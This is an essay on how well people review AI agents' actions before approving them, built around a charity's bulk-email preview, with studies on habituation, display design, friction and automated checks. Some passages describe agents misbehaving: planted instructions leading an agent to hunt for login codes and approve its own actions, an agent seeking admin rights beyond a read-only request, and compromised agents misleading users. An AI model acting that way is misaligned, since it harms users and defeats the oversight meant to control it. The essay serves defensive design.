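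The conditions favoured the participants, though. There were only 18 actions, and more than a third deserved refusal. Beforehand, the participants had also answered questions about whether an assistant should do things like buy an extra they hadn't requested, which must have made them more wary. They took about eight seconds per decision, which is enough to read a one-line description but not an email and its recipients.

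Their catch rate also depended heavily on the action. Twenty-seven of the 34 refused to let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call looked helpful, as most of an agent's unrequested actions probably do. None of the 18 actions was an email with a planted mistake in its text or recipients, so even the 59.6% is a rough guide to how often Janet would catch one.

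### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code's users seem far more critical of plans than of individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of the permission requests, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan is usually written for a person to read, and it comes before the work, when changing direction is still easy. Users presumably also see fewer plans than permission requests. Each of these differences would give them more reason to pay attention to a plan.

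But the figure is weak evidence of how well they review. Programmers often reject a plan to edit it, since they may like nine steps and want the tenth done differently. A long plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. And nobody planted errors in these plans, so the 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% figure. If half the plans deserved rejection, users approved at least a fifth of the bad ones. If only a tenth did, most of the rejections were matters of preference.

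Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

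This makes the 97% approval rate still harder to interpret. The people who find prompts most tiresome contribute fewer answers to it. If their rules mostly remove routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve refusal, which makes the rate look worse. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier post. The difference could come from more fatigue, a better agent or a different mix of prompts.

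### Habituation and earned trust

Researchers described this sort of clicking long before AI agents could send email. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They seemed to have learned from such agreements that clicking "Accept" was the only way to continue. If so, habituation can start before a person first sees a prompt, and dismissing cookie banners may make users less likely to read an agent's approval box.

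In the same experiment, polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent.

Three years later, Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, showed that many people do heed a warning. They used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and deceptive sites, and past a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a problem with a site's secure connection, the figure in Firefox was a third. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* puts it at 70% in Chrome. Design probably explains part of such a wide gap, although the two browsers also have different users. (These rates share the weakness of approval rates, because some of the warnings were presumably false alarms.)

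The good results for browser warnings may not carry over to confirmations. Most people rarely see a warning about a malicious site, and the warning itself is a sign that something is wrong. If Janet's agent asks her to confirm every email, she will see the same box for dozens of messages that are fine, and it will look no different when the list is wrong.

Reviewers who seem habituated may be responding sensibly to an agent that rarely gets things wrong. Suppose one email in 1,000 has a serious error and each email takes a minute to check properly. Even a reviewer who caught every error would spend nearly 17 hours checking emails for each error she found. That's a poor use of time for reminders to one colleague, but probably a good one for emails to 4,812 people.

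*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tries to distinguish habituation from growing trust in reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers approved more of the code, they wrote 28% fewer comments on it, and those whose approval rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The paper favours habituation, arguing that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before.

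That standard seems too strict. People check a trusted colleague's work less closely, and better code leaves less to comment on. *Habituation at the Gate* concedes that some of the reduced effort may be rational. A growing backlog may also push reviewers towards approval. Without planted errors, nobody can use the record to tell a reviewer whose trust is justified from one who has stopped reading.

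In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey, some software practitioners said they had given up on review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approvals may therefore reflect a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, and a permission system that learns from past answers could wrongly treat these approvals as signs of trust.

### Noticing that an agent is misleading

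Reviewers face a harder task when an attacker has compromised the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 303 people recruited online, most of whom used AI every day or frequently. Each participant completed three realistic tasks with an agent, without knowing that an attacker's material had compromised it. Among those who saw only a single warning about possible risks, at the start, 8.6% noticed that something was wrong. More insistent warnings raised the rate.

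The 8.6% comes from a questionnaire after the tasks, in which Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. It includes those who answered "Unsure" as well as "Yes". Because it doesn't count refusals, it isn't a catch rate. Someone who was unsure might still have clicked "Send", and someone who corrected something odd during the task might have forgotten it by the time of the questionnaire. Only 2.7% could also describe correctly what had happened.

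The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, both totalling 303 people. The text describes three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The results seem to be based on the sizes in the tables, because those reproduce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%, while the sizes in the text would give 17.8%.

Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having noticed something. This is consistent with the 14.1% if that rate is a share of tasks, with three tasks per person, and the 85 are people who noticed something in at least one task. The 8.6% would then also be a share of tasks, and as many as a quarter of the people in the one-time-notice group could have noticed something. Most people would still have missed everything, but fewer than the headline figure suggests.

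About three quarters of participants said beforehand that they often checked AI output, but their noticing rate was almost the same as that of the rest (8.26% and 8.22%). A manager will therefore learn very little by asking her staff whether they read the previews. Only 24% of the people who had received the one-time notice confirmed having seen it. In the task that participants considered most serious, a medical report, the noticing rate was 7.3%.

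In one task, reviewing and replying to email, 9.3% of participants noticed a problem under the one-time notice. Janet's situation is different because her agent isn't deceiving her. The participants also had no preview of a pending action and no explicit question to answer, so the study by Li and colleagues is better evidence about hidden attacks than about wrong mailing lists.

### The nearest evidence on messages

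There seems to be no published study in which people approve or refuse emails that an agent has written and addressed, some with planted mistakes. The closest is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. In it, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it.

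On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each one, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Unreadable commands or very rare errors can't explain the low catch rate, because the physicians were reading ordinary prose in their own field and more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error.

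Janet's message is easier to check than the physicians' replies, because she knows when Saturday's shift starts, while a physician may need medical knowledge or the patient's history to spot an error. But she also has to check the list of recipients, which her agent got wrong. The physicians didn't have to do this because they were replying to a patient who had already written to them. The study also had only 20 participants, all from one hospital system, so its estimate of the catch rate is not very precise.

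In clinics, people don't send everything that AI drafts for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilot projects seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

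This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they catch errors. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so many unused drafts may have had nothing wrong with them. An edit can also improve the tone but leave a false statement in place. Clinicians were still writing their own replies, with a draft as an optional start, whereas Janet has handed the whole job to her agent, which needs only a click to finish it.

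An organisation could measure how well its reviewers read previews by planting errors. The harness would occasionally show a preview with the wrong recipient list, record the reviewer's answer, and send nothing until the reviewer had seen the correct version. Useful results would take time, because three refusals in 20 tests couldn't distinguish a true catch rate of 5% from one of 30%. More frequent tests would give a quicker answer, but reviewers would soon start looking for the planted errors, and the results would no longer reflect how they normally read.

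## Which displays lead to better decisions

What an approval screen shows affects how many mistakes reviewers catch. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, they approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

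The simplest screen showed only a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments of the tool call. The "full log" screen also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in chronological order. The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, stated the combined effect of the pending action and the steps that led to it. It differed from the full log only in how it arranged the same facts.

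| Screen | Bad requests approved | Sound requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

### More facts, or the same facts better arranged

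Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Volunteers approved 66 of 120 bad requests when they saw the short description and 39 of 120 when they saw the full log. Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error for this difference, but it is probably too large to be due to chance.

About half of the improvement appeared as soon as the screen showed the exact arguments, which in Janet's case include the name of the wrong list. The full log added both the user's instructions and the agent's history, so the study can't show which helped more. Quoting the instructions adds far less to read, since Janet's request fits on one line and a log can run to several screens.

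Only the comparison between the log and the ledger isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged. Volunteers approved 39 bad requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between people, tasks and scenarios, the rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may be much better than the log or no better at all.

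A larger study could settle this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 32.5% and 24.2%, researchers would need about 460 bad requests per screen, nearly four times as many as in this study. That figure treats each decision as independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so they would need even more.

The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly better. The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved seven of 30 bad requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. The volunteer email involves only two steps, a search and a choice of list, so this weakness should matter less there.

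### What better catching costs

Volunteers also refused more of the sound requests as the screens became more detailed, from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the ledger. Half of all requests in the study were bad. Ordinary work has a larger share of sound requests, so these refusals matter more there.

Suppose one email in 100 is bad and people refuse at the same rates. Out of 1,000 emails, a reviewer who sees the short description would catch four or five of the ten bad ones and refuse about 83 sound ones. With the ledger, she would catch seven or eight and refuse about 140. She would catch roughly three more bad emails, but also refuse nearly 60 more sound ones and spend almost five more hours deciding.

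The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a bad request get used to approving. Nobody in the study saw a screen more than 14 times, including practice, so the study didn't test how well the ledger works on the two-hundredth email.

The volunteers had nothing of their own at stake, and the researchers don't report whether they assigned them to screens at random. If the assignment wasn't random, the people who used the ledger may already have been more careful than the others. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance, and they rightly call the results exploratory.

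### A display that makes people too sure

A good-looking display can make reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running record of its steps. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

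In the first study, participants gave the agent errands and checked its work. One errand was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another errand, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

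The researchers then designed a new display. It listed the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross, and the assumptions the agent had made. Each item linked to the relevant screenshots and text. Twelve new participants judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but catching one took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that the two extra correct judgments came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers.

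However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new display. There were only 11 wrong acceptances per display, and the interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes zero. The interval for the time saved includes zero. Both results need a larger test. They also concern finished answers, which participants could check by doing the task themselves in the browser.

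The rise in confidence is still plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to it. They wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. A line such as "All checks passed" in an email preview could mislead people in a similar way. The software may have checked only that the addresses are valid and that nobody on the list has opted out, but Janet might take the line to mean that it's the right list.

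The list of assumptions seems more useful. Participants liked it, and two used it to find errors in an earlier version of the display. For the volunteer email, the list could give Janet a specific assumption to disagree with, such as "The agent took 'the volunteers' to mean all 340 people."

### Warnings people can act on

In their experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues also compared three ways to warn people. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong. The rate was 20.0% when a small reminder appeared beside every response, and 25.0% when a dialog interrupted the work and required acknowledgement.

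The stronger warnings seem to help. The results tables list only 60 people each for the reminder and the dialog, so the difference between the two is too small to rank them. The dialog appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, unlike a confirmation shown before every email.

The dialog helped much more in the web search task than in the email task. In the search task, the noticing rate was 9.8% with the notice and 50% with the dialog. In the email task, the rates were 9.3% and 15%. If the 60 people who saw the dialog were spread evenly over the tasks, 15% is three people out of 20, so the exact figure means little. Li and colleagues think the difference comes from the effort of checking. Following up a search result takes little time, but checking whether an email is genuine takes longer, and a warning doesn't make it quicker.

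For Janet's preview, "278 of these people are not on Saturday's rota" would therefore be a better warning than "Please check the recipients carefully", because she wouldn't have to compare the recipients with the rota herself.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the dialog. Some explained that the alerts made the system seem safer.

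### Looking only at what the agent chose

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing an agent as it clicked through websites. The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent and could pause the video or skip ahead to object.

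The paper's table shows that people did better in ten of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent, the same in four and worse in two, although its text reports an improvement in 14. The biggest gain was for the ticked box, which 33.3% of people avoided when working alone and 80.0% avoided when overseeing the agent. Part of the improvement came from the agent itself, Operator, which the researchers had chosen as the most robust they tested. Participants also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it.

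But they noticed less of what was on the page. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they oversaw the agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The researchers call this attentional tunnelling.

Janet could easily make the same mistake. If the preview shows only "Volunteers (all): 340 people", she will check whether that list looks sensible and decide that it does. The other lists in her preview, such as "Volunteers (Saturday rota): 62 people", should make the problem easier to see. The study didn't test such a comparison, but some participants asked for the agent to offer a few options and let them choose.

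The study also gives some support for confirmations. Participants mostly let the agent carry on until something surprised them, but they almost always examined an action when the agent asked about it. They were watching short recordings with a researcher present, so Janet may check less carefully at her desk.

### Slowing the reviewer down on purpose

Some designers add deliberate friction, meaning extra effort or delay meant to make people think. In the classic experiment, *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), people made decisions with help from an AI. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), waiting for the AI's suggestion made people think more analytically and rely on it less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a related technique from this line of work, in which people commit to their own judgment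 before they see the AI's.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a later, less encouraging study with 373 participants, in which three such devices failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. People also tend to dislike friction most where it works best. So it makes sense to ask what mistake each device could catch in a bulk email, and what reviewers will do once they are used to it.

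**Typing the recipient count** is meant to catch a list of the wrong size. A simple version shows "4,812 people" and asks the user to type that number before sending. The user can copy the number without considering whether it's right, and probably will after a few emails.

It would be better for the software to ask Janet for the number before showing it, so that she answers from her own knowledge, and then compare her answer with the list. Habit does less damage this way, because even if she types "62" every week without thinking, the software will still stop an email to 340 people. When the numbers differ, the software should show her the two lists instead of an empty box, since a message such as "Wrong number, the list has 340 people" teaches her to type 340. Like any count, a typed one would still miss last Saturday's rota. None of the studies discussed here tested a typed count, so the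 case for it is an inference.

**A forced pause**, such as keeping the "Send" button grey for five seconds, is meant to prevent reflex clicks. It gives Janet time to notice a mistake but doesn't help her find one. She can also learn to switch to another window for the five seconds and come back to click. *Drag or Traction* (2026) reports that some designers using AI to develop ideas did other work during a forced delay. It also reports "friction fatigue", but all the designers met the different kinds of friction in the same order, so general tiredness may explain part of it.

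*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking in an experiment where 398 people each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group had to state a position and an argument for it before the chatbot would write text for them. For another group, the chatbot would write text after the same delays, regardless of what they had written. Everyone then judged eight short passages, half of them flawed, without AI help.

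The two groups identified flawed passages about equally well. The group that had to develop an argument first finished this part faster and classified the flaws better. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. The result offers some support for asking people to do something useful instead of making them wait, but it doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

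**A changing layout** is meant to slow habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested this on computer security warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Brain scans showed that people's response to a warning faded more slowly when its appearance kept changing. This result is about attention, though, and Janet could look at a colourful box without noticing that the list was wrong.

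Changing a preview's layout can slow a reviewer down, because she checks the recipients faster when she knows where they are. If the buttons move, she may press the wrong one. She may also get used to the changes if they never mean anything. It is better to keep the layout fixed and add a line only for a reason, such as an unusually large recipient list.

**A question the user must answer before the button works** can target a specific misunderstanding. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier example that required programmers to explain highlighted parts of AI-written code before they could use it. The test most similar to approving an agent's action is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), where 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each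 of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". People who answered only the assumptions question accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered only the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

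The paper's more detailed statistical model associates the assumptions question with less than half the odds of an accurate judgment, compared with "Proceed". But the model also contradicts the raw results by showing that people did better on the tasks with errors. The codes for accurate and inaccurate answers may be reversed. If so, the model favours the assumptions question. The researchers would need to check the coding before anyone could rely on the model.

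The questions also had no right or wrong answers, so a hurried participant could click anything and continue. Janet's question can have an answer that the software is able to check:

```
You asked:   "Tell the volunteers that Saturday starts at 10"

Who is this email for?

[This Saturday's rota]     [Drivers]     [Every volunteer]
```

If the harness asks Janet who should receive the message before it shows the agent's choice, it can compare her answer with the actual recipients. Unlike a typed count, this would catch the agent choosing last Saturday's rota by mistake. She might start clicking "This Saturday's rota" out of habit, but that only causes trouble when she means to write to someone else, and the harness would then report a mismatch. The bigger risk is that she learns to dismiss those warnings too.

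### Changes to the volunteer preview

Suppose Janet clicks "This Saturday's rota". The agent had chosen "Volunteers (all)", so the preview opens with the difference:

```
THE RECIPIENTS DON'T MATCH YOUR ANSWER

You chose:         This Saturday's rota     62 people
The agent chose:   Volunteers (all)        340 people

278 of these 340 people are not on the rota.

[Change to the 62 on the rota]     [Keep all 340]     [Refuse]
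```

If she changes the list, she still reviews the finished email before it goes out. The rest of the preview can stay much as it was, but the evidence for its parts varies a lot:

| Choice in the preview | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Exact recipients, sender and text | Tested: people approved fewer bad requests when they saw the exact arguments |
| Janet's request and the record of the agent's search | Tested, but only together |
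| A sentence about the effect, just above the buttons | Tested as part of the ledger, with an uncertain benefit over a log |
| Other lists beside the one the agent chose | Inferred from the narrow attention that Tang and colleagues observed |
| No "All checks passed" line | Inferred from the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found |
| A question about the audience before the preview | Inferred: Ghosh and colleagues tested questions about plans, with no clear benefit |
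| A fixed layout, with an extra line only when something is unusual | Inferred, partly from the dialog that Li and colleagues tested |
| No countdown before "Send" | Inferred from how people fill a delay |
| A button that corrects the list | Inferred: some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted more than "accept" or "reject" |

A developer with little time should start by showing the exact recipients, sender and text, because these displays have the clearest evidence and need no extra click from Janet. The question about the audience is less certain to help, and it should appear only for bulk email because Janet would soon resent answering it before every note to a colleague.

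## When to ask a person, and when another safeguard works better

Every confirmation takes some of Janet's time, and most of the emails she checks will be fine. A question is worth asking when the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an email contains a serious error, $c$ the catch rate, and $L$ the loss if the error goes out. The agent should ask if

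$$p \times c \times L > k + (1-p) \times f \times m$$

where $k$ is the cost of the review, $f$ the rate of false refusals, and $m$ the cost of one false refusal.

### A bulk email and a routine reply

Suppose the agent gets one email in 100 seriously wrong, and Janet catches 13.6% of the errors, like the testers in the Claude Code study. Reading a preview takes her 40 seconds, which costs $0.33 if her time is worth $30 an hour. For a bulk email that could do $5,000 of damage, the question prevents an average loss of

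$$0.01 \times 0.136 \times \$5{,}000 = \$6.80$$

The agent should ask. For a routine reply where a mistake would cost $5, the same calculation gives less than one cent, so the agent should send it without asking.

False refusals don't change much here. If Janet refuses 3% of sound emails and each refusal wastes four minutes, they add about six cents per email, and asking is worthwhile once the possible loss is above roughly $290. A better preview makes more emails worth asking about because it lowers that threshold. With a catch rate of 60%, about what people managed with one-line descriptions in the scripted-day experiment, the threshold drops to $65.

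The loss has to include what other people lose. If the volunteer email goes to the wrong list, 278 people who aren't on the rota each spend a minute reading it. At $30 an hour that is $139, and the question would prevent 19 cents of it on average. But if 20 of them also turn up for a shift they don't have and lose three hours each, the total rises to $1,939 and the question would prevent $2.64 on average. The agent should always ask when a loss can't sensibly be given a dollar value, such as the danger to the Afghans whose addresses the Ministry of Defence exposed.

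The rule compares asking with having no check, so it can make a question look better than it is. For the $5,000 email, asking reduces the expected loss only from $50 to $43.20, which is a good reason to look for other safeguards as well.

It also leaves out the effect of earlier questions on Janet's attention. If her catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the study's figures for early and late in a session, the value of asking about the $5,000 email would drop from $8.50 to $2.50. If 50 routine prompts caused the whole drop, each would reduce the value of that one question by 12 cents, in addition to taking up Janet's time. A developer should therefore leave out any question that only just passes the test.

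### When to ask during a long task

The rule doesn't settle when to ask during a task with many steps. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. One task was to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it to a reimbursement office. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

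The researchers built a model that schedules questions to minimise the total time this takes. It assumes that one wrong step makes every later step wrong. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next question comes after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m \bigl(t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\bigr)$$

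$P$ is the chance that the agent gets all the steps from $i+1$ to $j$ right, and $Q_m$ is the chance that its first error comes at step $m$. $V$ is the shortest expected time for the remaining steps. A longer gap between questions reduces checking time but raises $t_{\text{find}}$ and $t_{\text{redo}}$, because the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to repeat.

A program can find the best schedule for user checks by working backwards from the last step. In one example with five steps, the agent's chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every part of the process takes equally long. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule places checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. There is no check after step 4 because the agent has become reliable enough to risk two steps between checks.

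Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With the model's schedule, a task took 228.86 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds it took when the only check came at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. The schedule cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

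The average saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. By the paper's accuracy figures, the agents would finish about a third of these tasks without an error, and in those cases the extra questions would only take up time. The test with people also compared the schedule with only one alternative, a single check at the end. A simpler rule, such as a question every four steps, might have done as well.

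For email, the result somewhat supports asking about the audience before the agent writes anything, since a wrong list spoils every later step. But the model measures only time, on the assumption that the agent can redo a bad step. An email to the wrong 4,812 people would count as a few minutes of rework. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, giving an email to the wrong recipient as an example of a consequence they left out. They suggest that future systems could have mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

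The preferences of the study's participants also show why users shouldn't decide how often an agent asks for confirmation based on how trivial a task seems. Many considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. An email about a start time also seems trivial, but an agent could still get it wrong.

### Sorting actions before asking

A product can ask the user fewer questions by sorting actions first. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent of the same name that does this with a two-stage filter called ActionGuard. The first stage uses the developer's label for each type of action, which is always, never or possibly irreversible. The system asks the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and lets the agent go ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling. Possibly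 irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, go to the second stage, where a language model reads the proposed action and the history and decides whether the user has to approve it.

The model's instructions list sending an email among the actions that need approval, and tell it to ask when unsure. But in a browser, nothing sets the "Send" button apart from other buttons, so stopping for approval depends on the model recognising what the click will do. An agent with a dedicated tool for sending email doesn't need that judgment, because the developer can label the tool "always irreversible". The harness can then use the number of recipients to decide which emails need a full preview.

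Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions, and none succeeded. The tests don't show how much ActionGuard contributed, because the agent also worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's files or passwords. In three tests, the agent asked for permission to read a private file and would have failed even with approval, because the file wasn't there. In another, it printed the system's settings as requested, and these contained no secret keys only because of the sandbox. None of the tests involved an honest mistake about a recipient.

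When the researchers switched the protections off in a development version, planted instructions got the agent to search a user's email for one-time login codes, and to log into its own control page and approve its own actions. Janet's "Send" button therefore has to be somewhere her agent can't click it.

Twelve people who tried the system had mixed views on how often it asked for approval. Six thought it needn't ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted it to ask about payments, and one mentioned sending emails. Three found it excessive to be asked to approve a change they had just requested to the plan. The same complaint would apply to an email agent that asks Janet to confirm the list she has just picked, unless it also shows her something new.

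### Limits that work without a reviewer

Some safeguards work even if Janet isn't paying attention. The simplest is to let the agent write drafts but give it no way to send them. Even if the agent loses its instructions or follows an attacker's, it can't email anyone. Janet sends each draft from her own mail program, where any warnings about large groups or outside recipients will appear as usual. She can still send a bad draft without reading it. This arrangement suits letters to one person better than bulk email, because a single draft is a poor preview of a mail merge.

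An allowlist restricts the addresses an agent may write to. Nylas calls it the most effective of its safeguards because it blocks anything unknown by default. Nylas's sample code checks the domain of every address, the part after the @ sign, and rejects the whole email if any domain isn't on the list. This stops the agent from writing to an address that it invented or an attacker supplied, unless the domain is on the list. It doesn't stop an email to the wrong person at an allowed company. It also offers little protection to the charity, whose volunteers use personal addresses, because allowing gmail.com allows anyone with a Gmail address.

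The charity could list exact addresses instead. If only the 62 people on Saturday's rota are on the allowlist, the software blocks an email to all 340 volunteers. But Janet has to choose the list herself, because an agent that misunderstood "the volunteers" would make the same mistake when building it. Nylas concedes that an allowlist is wrong for a sales agent that has to write to strangers. For such an agent, it recommends a limit on volume, human approval and a check for unusual recipients.

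A cap limits how much an agent can send. Nylas suggests starting with 50 sends an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, mainly to stop an agent stuck in a loop. To catch a wrong list, the cap has to count resolved recipients. A limit of 100 per email would let the charity's message to 62 people through and stop the ones to 340 and 4,812. It would miss mistakes that don't push the count over the limit, such as using last Saturday's rota or writing to a single stranger. Exceeding the cap can bring up the full preview instead of blocking the email for good. Janet then sees a question only when the number is unusual, so she has less reason to click it away.

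Sending a small first batch limits the damage if other safeguards fail. Suppose the software emails ten of the 340 people, waits an hour and then sends the rest. About eight of the ten won't be on the rota. If each of them has a one in ten chance of replying within the hour to ask whether they're working on Saturday, Janet has a 57% chance of hearing about the mistake before the other 330 emails go out. This compares well with the catch rates for people who click through prompts, although the one in ten is a guess and Janet has to read the replies.

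A first batch is unlikely to reveal a single wrong recipient. If one of 62 recipients is a stranger, a random batch of ten has only a 16% chance of including him, and if it does, he has already received the email. A first batch also won't reveal people the agent left out, because they can't reply to a message they never got. A test copy sent to Janet can help her catch broken links and odd formatting, but not errors in the recipient list.

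With delayed sending, the software holds a finished email for, say, an hour and tells Janet that it will go out unless she cancels. This helps with mistakes that people notice only after they have moved on to something else. It also gives Helen, the director, time to object to an email in her name if the software notifies her too. But as with "undo send", the email goes out if nobody responds, so a delay is a weak safeguard against a $5,000 mistake. It is a reasonable one for non-urgent mail that falls below the threshold for asking a person.

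### What automated checks catch

An automated check can read every action in full and doesn't get tired. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 143, and the check had missed only six of those, so the two together would have caught 943.

People added very little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). Some commands were presumably harder to recognise as dangerous.

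This has an awkward consequence for the expected-cost rule. Suppose an automated check worked equally well on Janet's bulk email. A question on top of it would catch six more errors in every 1,053, and its value would drop from $6.80 to

$$0.01 \times \frac{6}{1{,}053} \times \$5{,}000 \approx \$0.28$$

That is less than the $0.33 it costs to ask, so the agent should send even the $5,000 email without a question.

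The argument depends on the check working as well for email as it does for commands, and there is good reason to doubt that. Anyone who understands a command that deletes a live database can see that it's dangerous, but the volunteer email looks fine whichever list it goes to, and Janet may be the only one who knows which list is wrong. A second model that reads the same request and search results as the agent could easily make the same mistake. In that case Janet and the check would miss different errors, and her review would add much more than six in 1,053.

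A check can still catch some errors in email, however. In one of Anthropic's incidents, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. The check detected that this went beyond the request. A similar check might detect that a message about Saturday was going to far more people than were on the Saturday rota, if the search results included both lists. It can also look for bank details going to a shared channel, or for instructions that came from a forwarded message instead of from Janet. It may well be better than Janet at catching those errors.

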